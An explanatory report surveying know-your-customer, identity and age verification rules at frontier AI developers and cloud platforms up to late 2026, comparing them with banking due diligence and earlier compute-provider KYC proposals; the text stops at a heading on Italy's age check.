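# Know-your-customer policies at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier AI developers

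## What know-your-customer checks are and why AI developers use them

Know-your-customer (KYC) policies are the procedures a business uses to identify its customers, assess the risk each one poses, and monitor their accounts afterwards. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, adopted parts of the practice only recently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began asking some organisations for a government ID in April 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced passport-and-selfie checks a year later. Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, and its smaller rivals face the same decisions about what to ask, whom to ask, and when.

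### The three steps, in a bank and at an AI company

The international standard for banks comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. *Recommendation 10*, the central rule, which FATF's Caribbean affiliate (CFATF) reprints, bars banks from keeping anonymous accounts. A bank must identify the customer and check that identity against reliable, independent documents. It must also take reasonable steps to do the same for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The bank must understand what the account is for and keep comparing transactions with what it knows of the customer's business. If it cannot do all this, it must refuse or close the account and consider reporting the customer to the authorities.

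National rules set the exact thresholds. In the US, a bank must identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of a company that opens an account, plus one individual who controls the company, according to *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau.

How thoroughly a bank checks a customer depends on the risk. The FATF's guidance lists non-resident customers, unusually complex ownership and business that is not face-to-face as signs of higher risk, and treats listed companies and public bodies as lower risk. By that list, nearly every customer of an AI company would start as higher risk, since hardly any of them meet staff in person. Bank supervisors use "KYC" to mean more than the ID check that people often use the term for. *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001), a Basel Committee guideline that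 newer ones have since replaced, says that KYC goes "beyond simple account opening and record-keeping" and includes monitoring accounts for suspicious activity.

Identifying the customer is the part of know-your-customer checks that carries over most directly to AI. In August 2026 Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* listed what individuals should have ready: a physical photo ID and a phone for a possible live selfie. An organisation also had to supply its legal name, address and registration number. The list does not include who owns the organisation, which a bank would have to ask, though Anthropic may ask elsewhere.

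To judge risk, a bank wants to know where a customer's money comes from, whereas an AI developer needs to know what the customer will do with the model and how heavily they will use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, quotes one developer, apparently the chipmaker NVIDIA, that promises KYC screening "for users with high output needs". The review gave the same policy a score of zero for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient. Suspicion can also trigger a check. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesman describes ID requests as a way for a small set of flagged accounts to appeal. The customer's purpose matters most in vetted access programmes, which give approved customers weaker safeguards or a restricted model for work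 such as security testing.

An AI developer is in some ways better placed than a bank to monitor its customers, because it can keep the text of requests and answers, while a bank sees amounts and counterparties. Anthropic explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, one of its most capable models, so that it can study and stop "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A developer can do this monitoring and close an abusive account without knowing who the customer is, but identity matters when the same person returns with a new email address.

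### Five checks that are easy to confuse

An AI company may run any of five checks on a customer, and they establish quite different things.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in with an email address or phone number | Someone controls that mailbox or number | Their name, and how many other accounts they hold |
| Payment check | A card or other payment method works | Whether the payer is also the user |
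| Age assurance | The user is probably, or certainly, above a given age | Who the user is |
| Identity verification | A person matching a valid document took part in the check | Their purpose, their employer, and who uses the account afterwards |
| Business verification | The organisation exists and the applicant may act for it | Who owns it, and which staff or customers send the requests |

For a long time, companies normally collected only a customer's email and payment details, even if they rented out powerful computers. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked cloud companies what they collected before opening an account, and the replies described no uniform practice beyond those two items, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Chat apps asked for less. Intelligence Briefing's *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is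 Coming To An End*, a commentary from mid-2026, says a valid credit card was enough for a paid AI assistant and the free tier did not require one. A company learns very little about a customer who pays with a prepaid card.

Age assurance and identity verification cause the most confusion because they can use the same passport and camera, but they can reveal different amounts about the user to the AI company. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), a Chinese-language report, says that an adult whom OpenAI's software mistakes for a minor can correct the error by sending a document and a live selfie, and that OpenAI receives only the result "adult". For Anthropic's identity checks, the verification contractor Persona holds the images, but Anthropic can open the records there, for instance to review an appeal.

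### The routes to a model

Customers can reach a model by several routes. Someone who uses a chat app such as ChatGPT holds an account with its developer. Programmers can use an API, an interface through which their software sends requests to the model, and the account often belongs to an organisation. Cloud platforms such as Amazon's or Microsoft's can also sell access to a developer's model, in which case the customer deals with the cloud company. Another company's product, such as a customer-service bot, may run on the model without its users ever dealing with the developer. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine without an account.

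A check covers only the account on which the company carries it out, and people can reach a model through different kinds of account. The ID requirement that Anthropic announced for July 2026 covered the Free, Pro and Max plans of its chat app. Intelligence Briefing noted that it did not cover business plans or API access. OpenAI's organisation verification, which unlocks certain models on the API, does not identify people who use ChatGPT. Even a perfect check on an API customer does not identify that customer's own users, who may number in the thousands if the customer builds a popular app on the model.

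*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, treats this separation of roles as basic: the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it, and the user is separate from both. Intelligence Briefing suggests that the firm selling the final product could verify its own users and pass the result to the model's developer. Apps would then not have to send their customers to OpenAI or Anthropic for verification, but the developer would have to trust a check it did not perform. This cannot work when users download a model's weights and run it themselves, because no firm serves the model to them. Ansari draws on earlier work to argue that rules aimed only at large cloud companies would leave open-weight models ungoverned. Huxiu mentions local models as an option for users who refuse the checks, though these models are less capable.

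### The reasons companies give

Anthropic and OpenAI explain their identity checks in broad terms. Anthropic writes that verification helps it "prevent abuse, enforce our usage policies, and comply with legal obligations". OpenAI's undated help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* cites compliance, security and the need to make sure that users are eligible. Company statements and press reports point to four more specific aims.

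**Misuse.** Before it introduced organisation verification, OpenAI had announced that it would remove accounts from China and North Korea whose users it believed were engaged in surveillance and influence operations. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that announcement alongside OpenAI's explanation for the verification requirement, that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules. An ID check can make a ban harder to evade, since a new passport is harder to get than a new email address.

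Models can be copied through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, sometimes against the provider's terms. Didit's *KYC in the LLM Era* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic published evidence that three Chinese AI laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have stood out. It is hard to notice that thousands of accounts belong to one customer, but a document check makes each extra account harder to open. Didit, which sells identity checks, says it is no coincidence that Anthropic introduced them two months later. The timing is consistent with this, but Anthropic's help page does not mention distillation.

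**Sanctions and regional limits.** Anthropic and OpenAI both bar customers located in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea. Ordinary account details reveal little that helps enforce such restrictions, as a government order showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The usual identity checks would have solved only part of the problem, because Anthropic accepts driver's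 licences, which generally do not prove citizenship. To block only foreign nationals, a company would have to establish each user's nationality as well as identity, including for every employee of a business customer.

**Protection of minors.** On 20 January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under age. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, another Chinese-language report, says the system considers how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses the service, and the age they have stated. ChatGPT blocks potentially harmful content for users whom the system flags, and an adult can lift the limits with a live selfie, an ID or both, depending on the region. Legal requirements are part of the motive. Huxiu cites British rules that require "highly effective" age checks, with fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue, and age-verification duties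 in more than 25 US states. This aim needs the least information of the four because the company never has to learn the user's name.

### The 2023 proposal to check buyers of computing power

Researchers proposed KYC checks on AI developers before the developers began checking their own customers. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, or "compute", which many developers rent from cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argued that the US government should require cloud companies to run KYC checks on their largest AI customers, building on an idea Microsoft had already put forward. At the time, no US rule required cloud companies to verify who was renting their advanced chips.

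Their scheme uses a threshold, which they suggested setting at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out how much computation each customer has bought. As a customer nears the threshold, the company asks for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, personal details of the beneficial owners, and a general statement of purpose. Afterwards it watches for usage that doesn't match the stated purpose, such as a pattern typical of training when the customer said it would only run a finished model. It reports customers who match a high-risk profile to the government. It does not need to look at the customer's code or data for any of this.

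Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Once banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller sums to avoid being reported, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a training run among several cloud companies. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic described look like a similar tactic, in which one large customer appears to be many small ones.

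A US executive order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and a second, in October 2023, added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024. The rule had not taken effect by March 2025, the date of the copy used for AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Ansari lists the 2023 order as revoked.

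None of these plans was meant to cover people who only use a finished model. Egan and Heim left that use out of scope. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which developed the idea further, excluded services that offer ready-made models. The proposed rule covered services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", according to the definition quoted in Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. A chat app does not obviously fit that definition.

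Checking a model's users differs from checking a cloud company's customers. Egan and Heim expected their threshold to catch a handful of models, from customers who could spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run. Anthropic puts the number of its model's users in the hundreds of millions, and Ansari points out that checks on model use have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many of which come from software. The amount of use is also a poorer guide to danger than the size of a training run. A large training run is a reasonable sign that someone may be building a powerful model, but one short answer about a pathogen could matter more than a million about spreadsheets. However, the developer can read the requests, which the cloud company in the 2023 scheme would never have done. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training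 runs does not.

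## Identity checks on developers who use the API

Most developers can start using a frontier model's API without showing an ID. The companies ask for an account, contact details and a way to pay, and some reserve the right to ask for more later. OpenAI goes furthest beyond these basic requirements. Since April 2025 it has withheld some models and features from organisations until one of their members shows a government ID. Anthropic had added checks on businesses by August 2026, but it has not publicly said that they apply to ordinary API use. Google checks developers' age and payment details, and has required some customers to prove their identity.

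### What a developer needs to start

New Gemini API accounts start without payment details on a free tier that covers certain models, according to the 27 May 2026 version of Google's *Billing* guide. To reach the paid tier, a developer selects a country, enters contact details, adds a payment method and usually prepays at least $10 of credit. The account can then spend up to $250 a month. The cap rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to $20,000 or more after $1,000 in payments and 30 days.

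OpenAI sets higher usage limits for customers who have spent more. According to its *Changelog*, the company cut its usage tiers from five to three on 6 October 2026, and organisations move up automatically as they buy more credit. Anthropic collects an address when a developer sets up an organisation in its web console. Its undated help page *Add or update your Claude Console organization's tax or VAT ID* describes an optional tax number field that appears in some places.

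xAI, which makes the Grok models, let one person open several accounts with the same email address by using different sign-in methods, according to xAI's *FAQ* in a copy from April 2026. In its billing documentation, xAI offered payment by card or bank transfer and made tax information optional.

A payment record gives a company some protection without identifying the customer. A spending cap limits what a new account can do, but it is much less effective against someone with many accounts, since a hundred new paid accounts at Google could together spend $25,000 a month.

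### OpenAI's organisation verification in 2025

OpenAI introduced "Verified Organization" status in April 2025 as a way for developers to unlock its most advanced models. An organisation needed a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. Singh (2025) reported that not every organisation would be eligible. Developers completed the check on Persona's site. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that they needed a payment method on file before starting the check, even if they already held credit.

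Verification soon determined who could use several new releases. The most important were o3 and o4-mini, two "reasoning" models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Customers could receive summaries of those steps. They could also stream a response, which means receiving it piece by piece while the model is still writing. Developers' reports and the help text they quoted at the time give this picture of what OpenAI allowed without verification:

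| Model | What an unverified organisation could do in 2025 |
|---|---|
| o3 | Tiers 1–3: no access. Tiers 4–5: use it without streaming or reasoning summaries |
| o4-mini | Tiers 1–3: no access. Tiers 4–5: use and stream it without reasoning summaries |
| o1 and o3-mini | Use them without reasoning summaries |
| gpt-image-1 (images) | No access, even at tier 5 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | Use them without streaming |

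OpenAI had five usage tiers at the time, with tier 5 the highest. OpenAI said in its help text that some organisations might already have access without verification.

A customer's standing with OpenAI could be enough to use o3 without an ID check, but not to stream its responses. In *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, a developer asked o3 to count to ten, and the request worked normally. When the developer asked for the sum of one and one with streaming switched on, OpenAI returned an error telling the organisation to verify itself.

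OpenAI had a stricter rule for its image model, gpt-image-1. At launch, it wrote only that "some developers" might need to verify their organisation. In a forum thread about access to the model, a tier 5 customer posted the refusal they had received, and a reply explained that some "protected" models required verification even from customers in a high tier.

The restriction on streaming puzzled developers. In *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*, one developer argued that OpenAI should either open a model fully or restrict it fully. OpenAI had justified verification only in general terms, as a response to deliberate rule-breaking, and did not answer when IT Brew asked which threats it had in mind.

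OpenAI may restrict streaming because streamed text reaches the customer before a filter can examine the complete answer. Concern about distillation could explain the limit on reasoning summaries, which show a rival something of how the model reached its answer. IT Brew cited a January 2025 Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Distillation is a poor explanation for the streaming restriction, because customers who cannot stream an answer still receive the same text a little later. OpenAI has confirmed neither explanation.

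Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the measure was a "baby step". She said criminals can hijack the login of a customer who has passed the check, so companies also need to watch for unusual behaviour. She added that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not their individual users. One person's ID could therefore unlock a model for everyone who held the organisation's API keys, the secret codes that let software use the account.

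OpenAI has since given its customers better tools for both problems. In September 2026 it let administrators restrict who could create new keys and set a maximum lifetime for them, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful. Since June 2026 developers have also had a dashboard that sorts blocked requests by an identifier they attach for each of their users. The identifier is only as reliable as the developer's records.

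### What OpenAI restricts now

OpenAI still requires at least some customers to complete organisation verification before they use its GPT Image models. Its *Image generation* guide said on 21 September 2026 that developers "may need" to do so.

It is less clear which text models require verification. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two smaller GPT-6 models on 22 September, and its release notes listed no verification requirement for any of them. This suggests, but does not confirm, that developers can use them without verification. OpenAI's current help page, *API Organization Verification*, says customers may need verification for certain "products, features, models, or programs" but, unlike the 2025 help text, does not name the models. A developer may now learn of the requirement only when a prompt appears or a request fails.

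In the 2025 forum threads, one developer who had bought credit specifically to try o3 and o4-mini could not use either model because the verification link had expired. Another objected that OpenAI had not told customers about the selfie requirement before they paid.

Passing the check does not give a developer access to everything. OpenAI may also require a certain budget, a correctly set up project or a separate review. Approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another, and OpenAI's specialised models for security work and biology, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind, have their own approval programmes.

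### From one organisation every 90 days to one per person

OpenAI has also tightened the limit on how often someone can use an ID. By 10 August 2026, it allowed each person to verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who attempted several verifications could have their access blocked.

The new limit makes it much harder to assemble a large group of verified accounts. Verifying a hundred organisations within a year would now take a hundred people with valid IDs, compared with about 25 under the 90-day rule, which let one person verify about four organisations a year.

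The rule will inconvenience some honest customers. A consultant who runs accounts for several clients can verify only one account and must ask someone at each of the other clients to verify theirs. As the rule is worded, a person who has already verified a personal account could not verify their employer's. OpenAI does not explain what happens when the person who verified an organisation leaves it.

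Accepted documents include passports, driving licences, national ID cards and residence permits, but they must be physical. A developer in Poland who kept an ID and driving licence only on a phone reported in 2025 that OpenAI's check would not accept them. The 2026 rules still exclude digital IDs.

### OpenAI's checks on businesses

By August 2026, OpenAI had a separate verification process for businesses. Some of its products require this check, some require an individual's ID, and some require both. Advertisers need only the business check. In *How to get unstuck from "Business verification is not complete"*, the developer gary1001 describes the same requirement for submitting an app, and says OpenAI kept rejecting the submission even though the status of the developer's company was "Approved".

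A business must give its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its current address and contact details, and accurate information about what it does or how it intends to use OpenAI. It should also have current official documents ready. OpenAI may ask for a tax or registration number and for evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for the business. OpenAI may then check the answers against official registers or tax records, examine the documents and run "compliance or risk screening".

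These questions are closer to a bank's procedures than the 2025 check was, because OpenAI can compare a company's stated intended use with its later behaviour. OpenAI does not explain what its risk screening looks for, and the list of evidence does not include the company's beneficial owners.

A customer who is not approved can keep their existing access to OpenAI. The company does not manually override decisions or explain them further, and it offers retries or appeals only in some cases. A refusal changes little at first for a developer whose product works on an unrestricted model, but it could matter more as OpenAI retires older models. For example, it will shut down four older transcription models in February 2027. If OpenAI restricts the replacements for a retired model, unverified customers could have fewer options.

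OpenAI promises continued access only in its rules for organisation verification. It may also ask any user for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services at all. OpenAI states that it cannot make exceptions to this check, and it does not promise that someone who refuses will keep their account.

### Anthropic's business verification

Anthropic's identity page originally described checks on individuals only. By 6 August 2026 it had added business verification, which requires the organisation's representative to show a photo ID and supply the company's details. Anthropic lists an incorrect registration number among the reasons verification can fail, which suggests that it compares the number with an outside record. Unlike OpenAI, it does not list company documents or a description of the business among the things to prepare.

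As of 6 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was introducing both checks "for a few use cases". It might ask customers to verify when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Ordinary API use is not on that list, so a developer who opens an account and sends routine requests faces no published requirement to verify. However, the three triggers are broad enough to cover almost any account Anthropic chooses to examine.

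Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in a copy from 23 November 2026, give the company a more general power. They require API customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests "to verify Customer’s identity and use of the Services". These requests must support compliance with the usage policy. Because the clause covers use as well as identity, Anthropic could ask a customer to explain a strange pattern of API requests even if it already knew who the customer was.

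A customer who refuses could lose access. Anthropic may suspend service if it reasonably believes that a customer is violating the section of the contract that contains this duty. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer fixes the problem. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. The help page for verification covers failure but not refusal. Customers get several attempts and can then contact the company through a form.

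OpenAI's customers can decline organisation verification and keep using their current models, but they may not know which new models will require it. Anthropic does not name any models that require verification, and its API customers have agreed in advance to answer its questions.

### Google's separate checks

Developers often reach Gemini through AI Studio, Google's site for trying out models and creating API keys. On Google's developer forum, some have reported problems with "verification", most of which concern age, account security or payment.

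**Age.** AI Studio users must be adults. In *Request for manual review*, a user said an error had blocked their API project and traced it to an age check they had not completed. In *AI Studio redirects me to "Available regions for Google AI Studio"*, another user said Google would accept only an ID or a credit card as proof of age. They refused to provide either, and reported that the Gemini chat app still worked. When Google takes an ID for this purpose, it is checking the user's age, not their identity.

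In *Unable to access Google AI Studio due to incorrect region detection*, Kovalenko reports that she could not open AI Studio although she had already proved her age. A reply advised her to confirm a phone number and turn on two-step sign-in, which requires a second proof besides the password. It added that if this failed, she could buy credit or attach a billing account but would lose her free quota. These steps make accounts harder to steal and to create in bulk.

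**Payment.** Google sometimes requires cloud customers to prove that they are authorized to use the card or bank account on file. They submit an image of a credit card, debit card or bank statement through the form *Verify payment information to continue* (September 2025 copy). Customers must cover all but the last four digits of the number, and Google deletes the documents after 90 days. This check connects a person to a payment method but does not require a government ID.

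At least one developer has faced an identity check. Prepmind_AI wrote in *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)* that every request failed on the day a project was due, despite an active billing account and a valid payment method. A reply confirmed that Google would not apply prepaid credit to the project while identity verification on the billing account was pending. It suggested creating a key on the free tier, switching to a billing account that had already passed verification, or sending requests through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses.

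If those suggestions were correct, the check restricted only the use of prepaid credit, and the developer could have used the Gemini API the same day without completing the check. The credit balance was in rupees, so the check may also have depended on the country or its payment rules.

Google does not appear to have published a rule requiring identity verification for ordinary use of the Gemini API. Its billing guide covers prepayment, spending caps and suspended accounts in detail but does not mention such a requirement. Forum posts show that some customers do face identity checks, but not how many or what triggers the checks.

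### xAI and the cloud platforms

Business customers of xAI now sign a contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, rely heavily on customers' promises. The customer warrants that it legally exists and that neither it nor, among others, anyone who owns at least half of it is on a sanctions list. The clauses on customers' duties, suspension and sanctions do not require identity documents. SpaceXSI may monitor how customers use its models and can ask for logs and records if it suspects a breach.

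Some SpaceXSI customers can greatly limit that monitoring by choosing the "zero data retention" version of the API. The company then deletes their requests and answers within an hour and keeps no copies, even for safety purposes, so it can catch misuse only while it is handling a request. It also has no published identity check for these customers when they start using the API.

A model maker's rules may still apply to developers who use its model through a cloud company. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's undated terms for its cloud platform, repeats Anthropic's clause on verifying identity and use, so Claude customers there have the same duty to cooperate. In *Need help with azure openai organization verification for o3 streaming*, Kannan (2025) reported getting OpenAI's verification error on Microsoft's Azure platform in April 2025 and asked whether it was a bug.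 Litan told IT Brew that Microsoft's Entra ID, which manages staff logins, fits into companies' own identity systems better than OpenAI's check does. Such a system can show which employee is signing in, which is different from checking the company that employs them.

### The rules by company

| Company and date of the rule | Trigger | Evidence asked | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, identity check, 22 October 2026 | Certain models, features and products, which may include GPT Image models | Physical government ID and possibly a selfie; one account or organisation per person | Customer keeps existing access but cannot use whatever requires the check |
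| OpenAI, business check, 22 October 2026 | Advertising and certain other products | Legal name, address, activities or intended use, and official documents; if requested, a registration or tax number and proof of authority | Customer keeps existing access but cannot use whatever requires the check |
| Anthropic, business check, 6 November 2026 | Certain capabilities, integrity checks, and safety or compliance measures; ordinary API use not named | Legal name, address, registration number, and the representative's photo ID and possibly selfie | Not stated |
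| Anthropic, API contract, 23 November 2026 | A reasonable request from Anthropic | Information that verifies the customer's identity and use | Anthropic may suspend access |
| Google, paid Gemini API, 27 May 2026 | Moving from the free tier to the paid tier | Country, contact details, payment method and usually $10 of credit; no published identity requirement found | Customer stays on the free tier |
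| Google, payment check, September 2025 | A problem verifying the payment method | Image of a payment card or bank statement | Not stated; the form refers to a temporary suspension |
| Prepmind_AI, report of a Google identity check, 2026 | No published trigger found | Identity documents | Prepaid credit unusable while the check is pending |
| xAI, account rules, April 2026 | Opening an API account | A sign-in method; no published identity requirement found | Not applicable |
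| SpaceXSI, API contract, 27 October 2026 | Signing the contract | Promises about legal existence and sanctions; no published identity requirement found | Not applicable |
| AWS, terms for Claude on Bedrock, undated | A reasonable request from Anthropic | Information that verifies the customer's identity and use | Not stated in the clause |

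## Identity checks on people who use the chat apps

Most people can use Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini without showing an ID. When a company does ask for a document, it may be checking who the user is or only whether they are an adult, and the consequences of refusing depend on which. Anthropic runs both kinds of check on Claude users. OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT deal mainly with age, though the company can also ask users to prove their identity. Google checks the ages of Google account holders and does not appear to have published an identity requirement for the Gemini app.

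### Who has to show Anthropic an ID

Anthropic had a help page on identity verification by 17 April 2026, when Business Today (2026) reported on it. A copy from May lists three broad triggers that Anthropic later applied to businesses: certain capabilities, "routine" integrity checks, and safety and compliance measures. Anthropic does not name the capabilities. The word "routine" suggests that Anthropic could check someone who has done nothing unusual.

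Anthropic's spokespeople have described a much narrower policy. In April one told Business Insider, in a statement Business Today repeated, that the checks applied to "a small number of cases" in which a user's activity pointed to fraud or abuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic spoke in June of a "small subset of users" whom the company had flagged for possible violations but had not banned. Verification gave these users a way to appeal instead of losing their accounts. SC Media attributes the same explanation to another spokesperson, Michael Aciman.

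The two accounts conflict over whether a user who has raised no suspicion could be asked for ID. The spokespeople's description implies that this would never happen, but the help page's wording allows it when the user simply opens certain features. Both may be accurate if the page lists everything Anthropic might do and the spokespeople were describing what it was doing at the time.

The help page is the better guide to what Anthropic could ask in future, because it still listed all three triggers in November 2026, five months after the narrower statements. Wallstreetcn also reports that Anthropic told users in June that it might extend verification as Claude took on more complex tasks for them. Neither the page nor the spokespeople's statements include the number of users checked, so it is hard to tell how rare the checks are.

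It is also unclear how an ID would settle an appeal, since a passport doesn't show why someone asked Claude about malware. An ID would help more if Anthropic suspected that one person was running dozens of accounts, because a real customer could use it to prove that they had only one.

### The privacy policy of 8 July 2026

Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June 2026, which took effect a month later. The company says in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that it may ask users to confirm their age or identity "to help keep our services safe and secure". The changes apply only to consumer accounts.

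ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, has compared the text with the previous version. The new policy adds a category called "Verification Data". Depending on the method, this can include:

- an image of the user's ID and the details on it, such as the ID number and date of birth
- a photo or video of the user
- a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces
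- the result of the check.

The help page was already up in April, so the policy did not start the identity checks. The version in force since January had no such category, even though by May the help page referred users to the privacy policy for details of how Anthropic handled their data.

Under the new policy, Anthropic may ask for a check "in certain circumstances", but Techzine noted that it does not explain what those are. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might want the checks so that it could bring back Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the models it had just switched off under the US government's order. Shihipar told reporters that the policy had nothing to do with either model. Anthropic published the policy four days before the order of 12 June, which supports his statement.

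Anthropic words the request as voluntary. Its policy describes the data it will collect "if you choose to do so" and lists consent as one legal basis for using biometric data. Consent means less if the alternative is losing an account, and Anthropic does not say in the policy or help page what happens to users who refuse. If Shihipar's description is right, a flagged user who refuses gives up this route of appeal and will probably lose the account. A user asked when opening a particular feature might lose only that feature, but this is a guess.

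The two documents also differ on who might receive the data. On the help page, Anthropic promises to share identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners, unless the law requires it to answer a valid legal demand. The privacy policy has a broader clause for personal data in general. It allows disclosure to authorities or other third parties if Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with fraud or enforce its terms.

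### Losing a Claude account after the check

Anthropic can ban users even after they verify their identity. In May, its help page entry on such bans gave four possible reasons: repeated violations of the usage policy, other breaches of the terms, use by someone under 18, and opening the account from an unsupported location. By November, Anthropic had shortened the entry, which now gives only violations of the policy or terms as examples.

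Some Russian citizens suspect that Anthropic suspended their accounts because of their passports. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported on 30 October that several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had their accounts suspended after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. The rule it published in May concerned where someone opened an account, which a passport does not establish. If Anthropic suspended people for their nationality, it was applying a stricter rule than the one on its help page.

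Banned users can still log in to appeal. They can also delete their accounts and export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

### Claude's separate age check

Users must confirm that they are at least 18 when they open a Claude account. If Anthropic later detects signs that a user is younger, it disables the account and emails the user a link to an age check run by Yoti, a different contractor from the one that handles its identity checks. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, an undated help page, lists three ways to pass. The user can take a selfie from which Yoti's software estimates their age, photograph an ID, or share an "over 18" result from Yoti's own app. Anthropic restores the accounts of users who pass.

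The Yoti check reveals much less about a user than the identity check does. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail and never sees the ID or the selfie, and a user who chooses the selfie does not need an ID.

New laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to app developers. If the store lists someone as under 18, they cannot sign in to the Claude mobile app. Anthropic cannot change the store's records, so an adult wrongly listed as a minor has to ask the store to correct the error.

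### How ChatGPT decides who is an adult

OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages in 2025, after news stories and lawsuits blamed chatbots for a role in teenagers' suicides. The company acknowledged that asking some adults for ID would be "a privacy compromise", as 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported. In November, PiunikaWeb (2025) wrote that free and paying users were complaining about unexpected messages, sent before the system's official launch, that identified them as minors and asked for a government ID.

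OpenAI officially launched age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow some weeks later. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (28 November 2026 copy) now lists the general topics users talk about, along with account details and habits, among the things the system considers. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gives at sign-up. It can also change over time, so ChatGPT may start to treat someone as a teenager after months of treating them as an adult.

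OpenAI applies its under-18 settings when its age-prediction system cannot estimate someone's age confidently or lacks information, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). This should let fewer minors through but wrongly restrict more adults. OpenAI gives no error rate in the launch post or on the help page, so outsiders cannot tell how many adults are affected.

If the system classifies a user as a minor, they keep their account, but OpenAI moves them to "ChatGPT for Teens" and notifies them by email and with a prompt in ChatGPT. This version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and some other sensitive material, and it shows no ads.

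An adult can then restore full access in four steps:

1. Open the account settings, select "Age" and then "Verify age".
2. Follow the link to Persona.
3. Provide a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. The user may cover the ID number but not their name, date of birth or photo.
4. Wait for ChatGPT to remove the restrictions, which may take a short time.

OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they verify it. It receives their date of birth or an age estimate from Persona, but not the ID or selfie. In January it promised that users whose age it had misjudged would "always" have a quick way to correct the mistake. By November it had added that this option was not available on every account, although adults could still verify their age at any time if a new prediction had moved them to the teen version.

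OpenAI states that people who don't verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections, so an adult who refuses the check keeps the account but loses access to some content. A failed check may have the same result.

### Italy's compulsory age check

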